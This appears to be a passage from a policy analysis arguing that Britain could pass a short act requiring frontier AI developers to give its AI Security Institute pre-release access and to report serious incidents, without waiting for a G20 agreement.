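How much Britain can demand of AI developers depends on what compliance would cost them. Suppose a developer makes £300 million a year in profit from British customers. If giving AISI early access to its models cost £5 million a year, the developer would pay that to stay. If Britain instead ordered a delay to the worldwide release that cost £2 billion, the developer would do better to leave. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that Britain could obtain information by itself, and perhaps keep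 a dangerous product off its own market. It could not slow the global race without other states, because that is a collective action problem. Even a ban on British sales would do little about a model whose files anyone can download. The business committee is particularly worried about Chinese models of this kind.

Ministers' fear of losing investment is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output by raising productivity. Most of that would come from ordinary businesses using AI, so Britain would lose far more if developers withheld their products than if one of them opened its next research office abroad. The committee argues that safety rules would help, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. That is plausible, though the committee's summary gives no measure of how much adoption depends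 on regulation. A duty to give testers access seems unlikely to drive developers away, since several already give it to AISI.

The worry that early rules will fit badly is more convincing, but access to models and prompt incident reports would remain useful even if danger thresholds and test methods changed completely. Parliament can also leave the technical details to regulations, which ministers can change faster than an act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough reports that by mid-October they had not used these powers.

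Diplomacy is another reason to delay the bill. Burnham wants Britain to act as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. A country that has just passed its own law may seem to be promoting that law. But a government asking twenty others to require incident reports is in a weak position if it does not require them itself. Britain had also passed up an easy chance to support an international text. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reports that by 22 September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

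### If agreement comes late

The summit is almost a year after AISI's letter. Even if it succeeds, Britain would still have to pass a law, because G20 declarations are not binding. That law's duties might not apply until 2029. By Amodei's September estimate, AI agents could be capable of causing a catastrophe before the summit. He may be wrong, but Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before then.

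The summit may also fail. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, and Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety two months earlier. If British legislation has to wait for common principles, any large member can delay it by refusing to agree, even if that member has no view on the British bill.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place duties mostly on the possible victims of an attack. Operators of essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would not require a developer to report an attack merely because its model had carried it out. Three days after an apparently AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham conceded that the bill does not fully address the challenges of AI, according to Business Quarter. The government has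 promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services.

Britain could put much of the second and third guardrails into law on its own. A short act could require developers that sell frontier models in Britain to give AISI access before release and to report serious incidents, and could name the minister or regulator who may suspend British sales. Parliament could amend the act if the G20 later agreed on something better. The pace of AI development would still be left to the summit, but a British minister or regulator would have the authority to act the next time AISI found a dangerous fault in a model.
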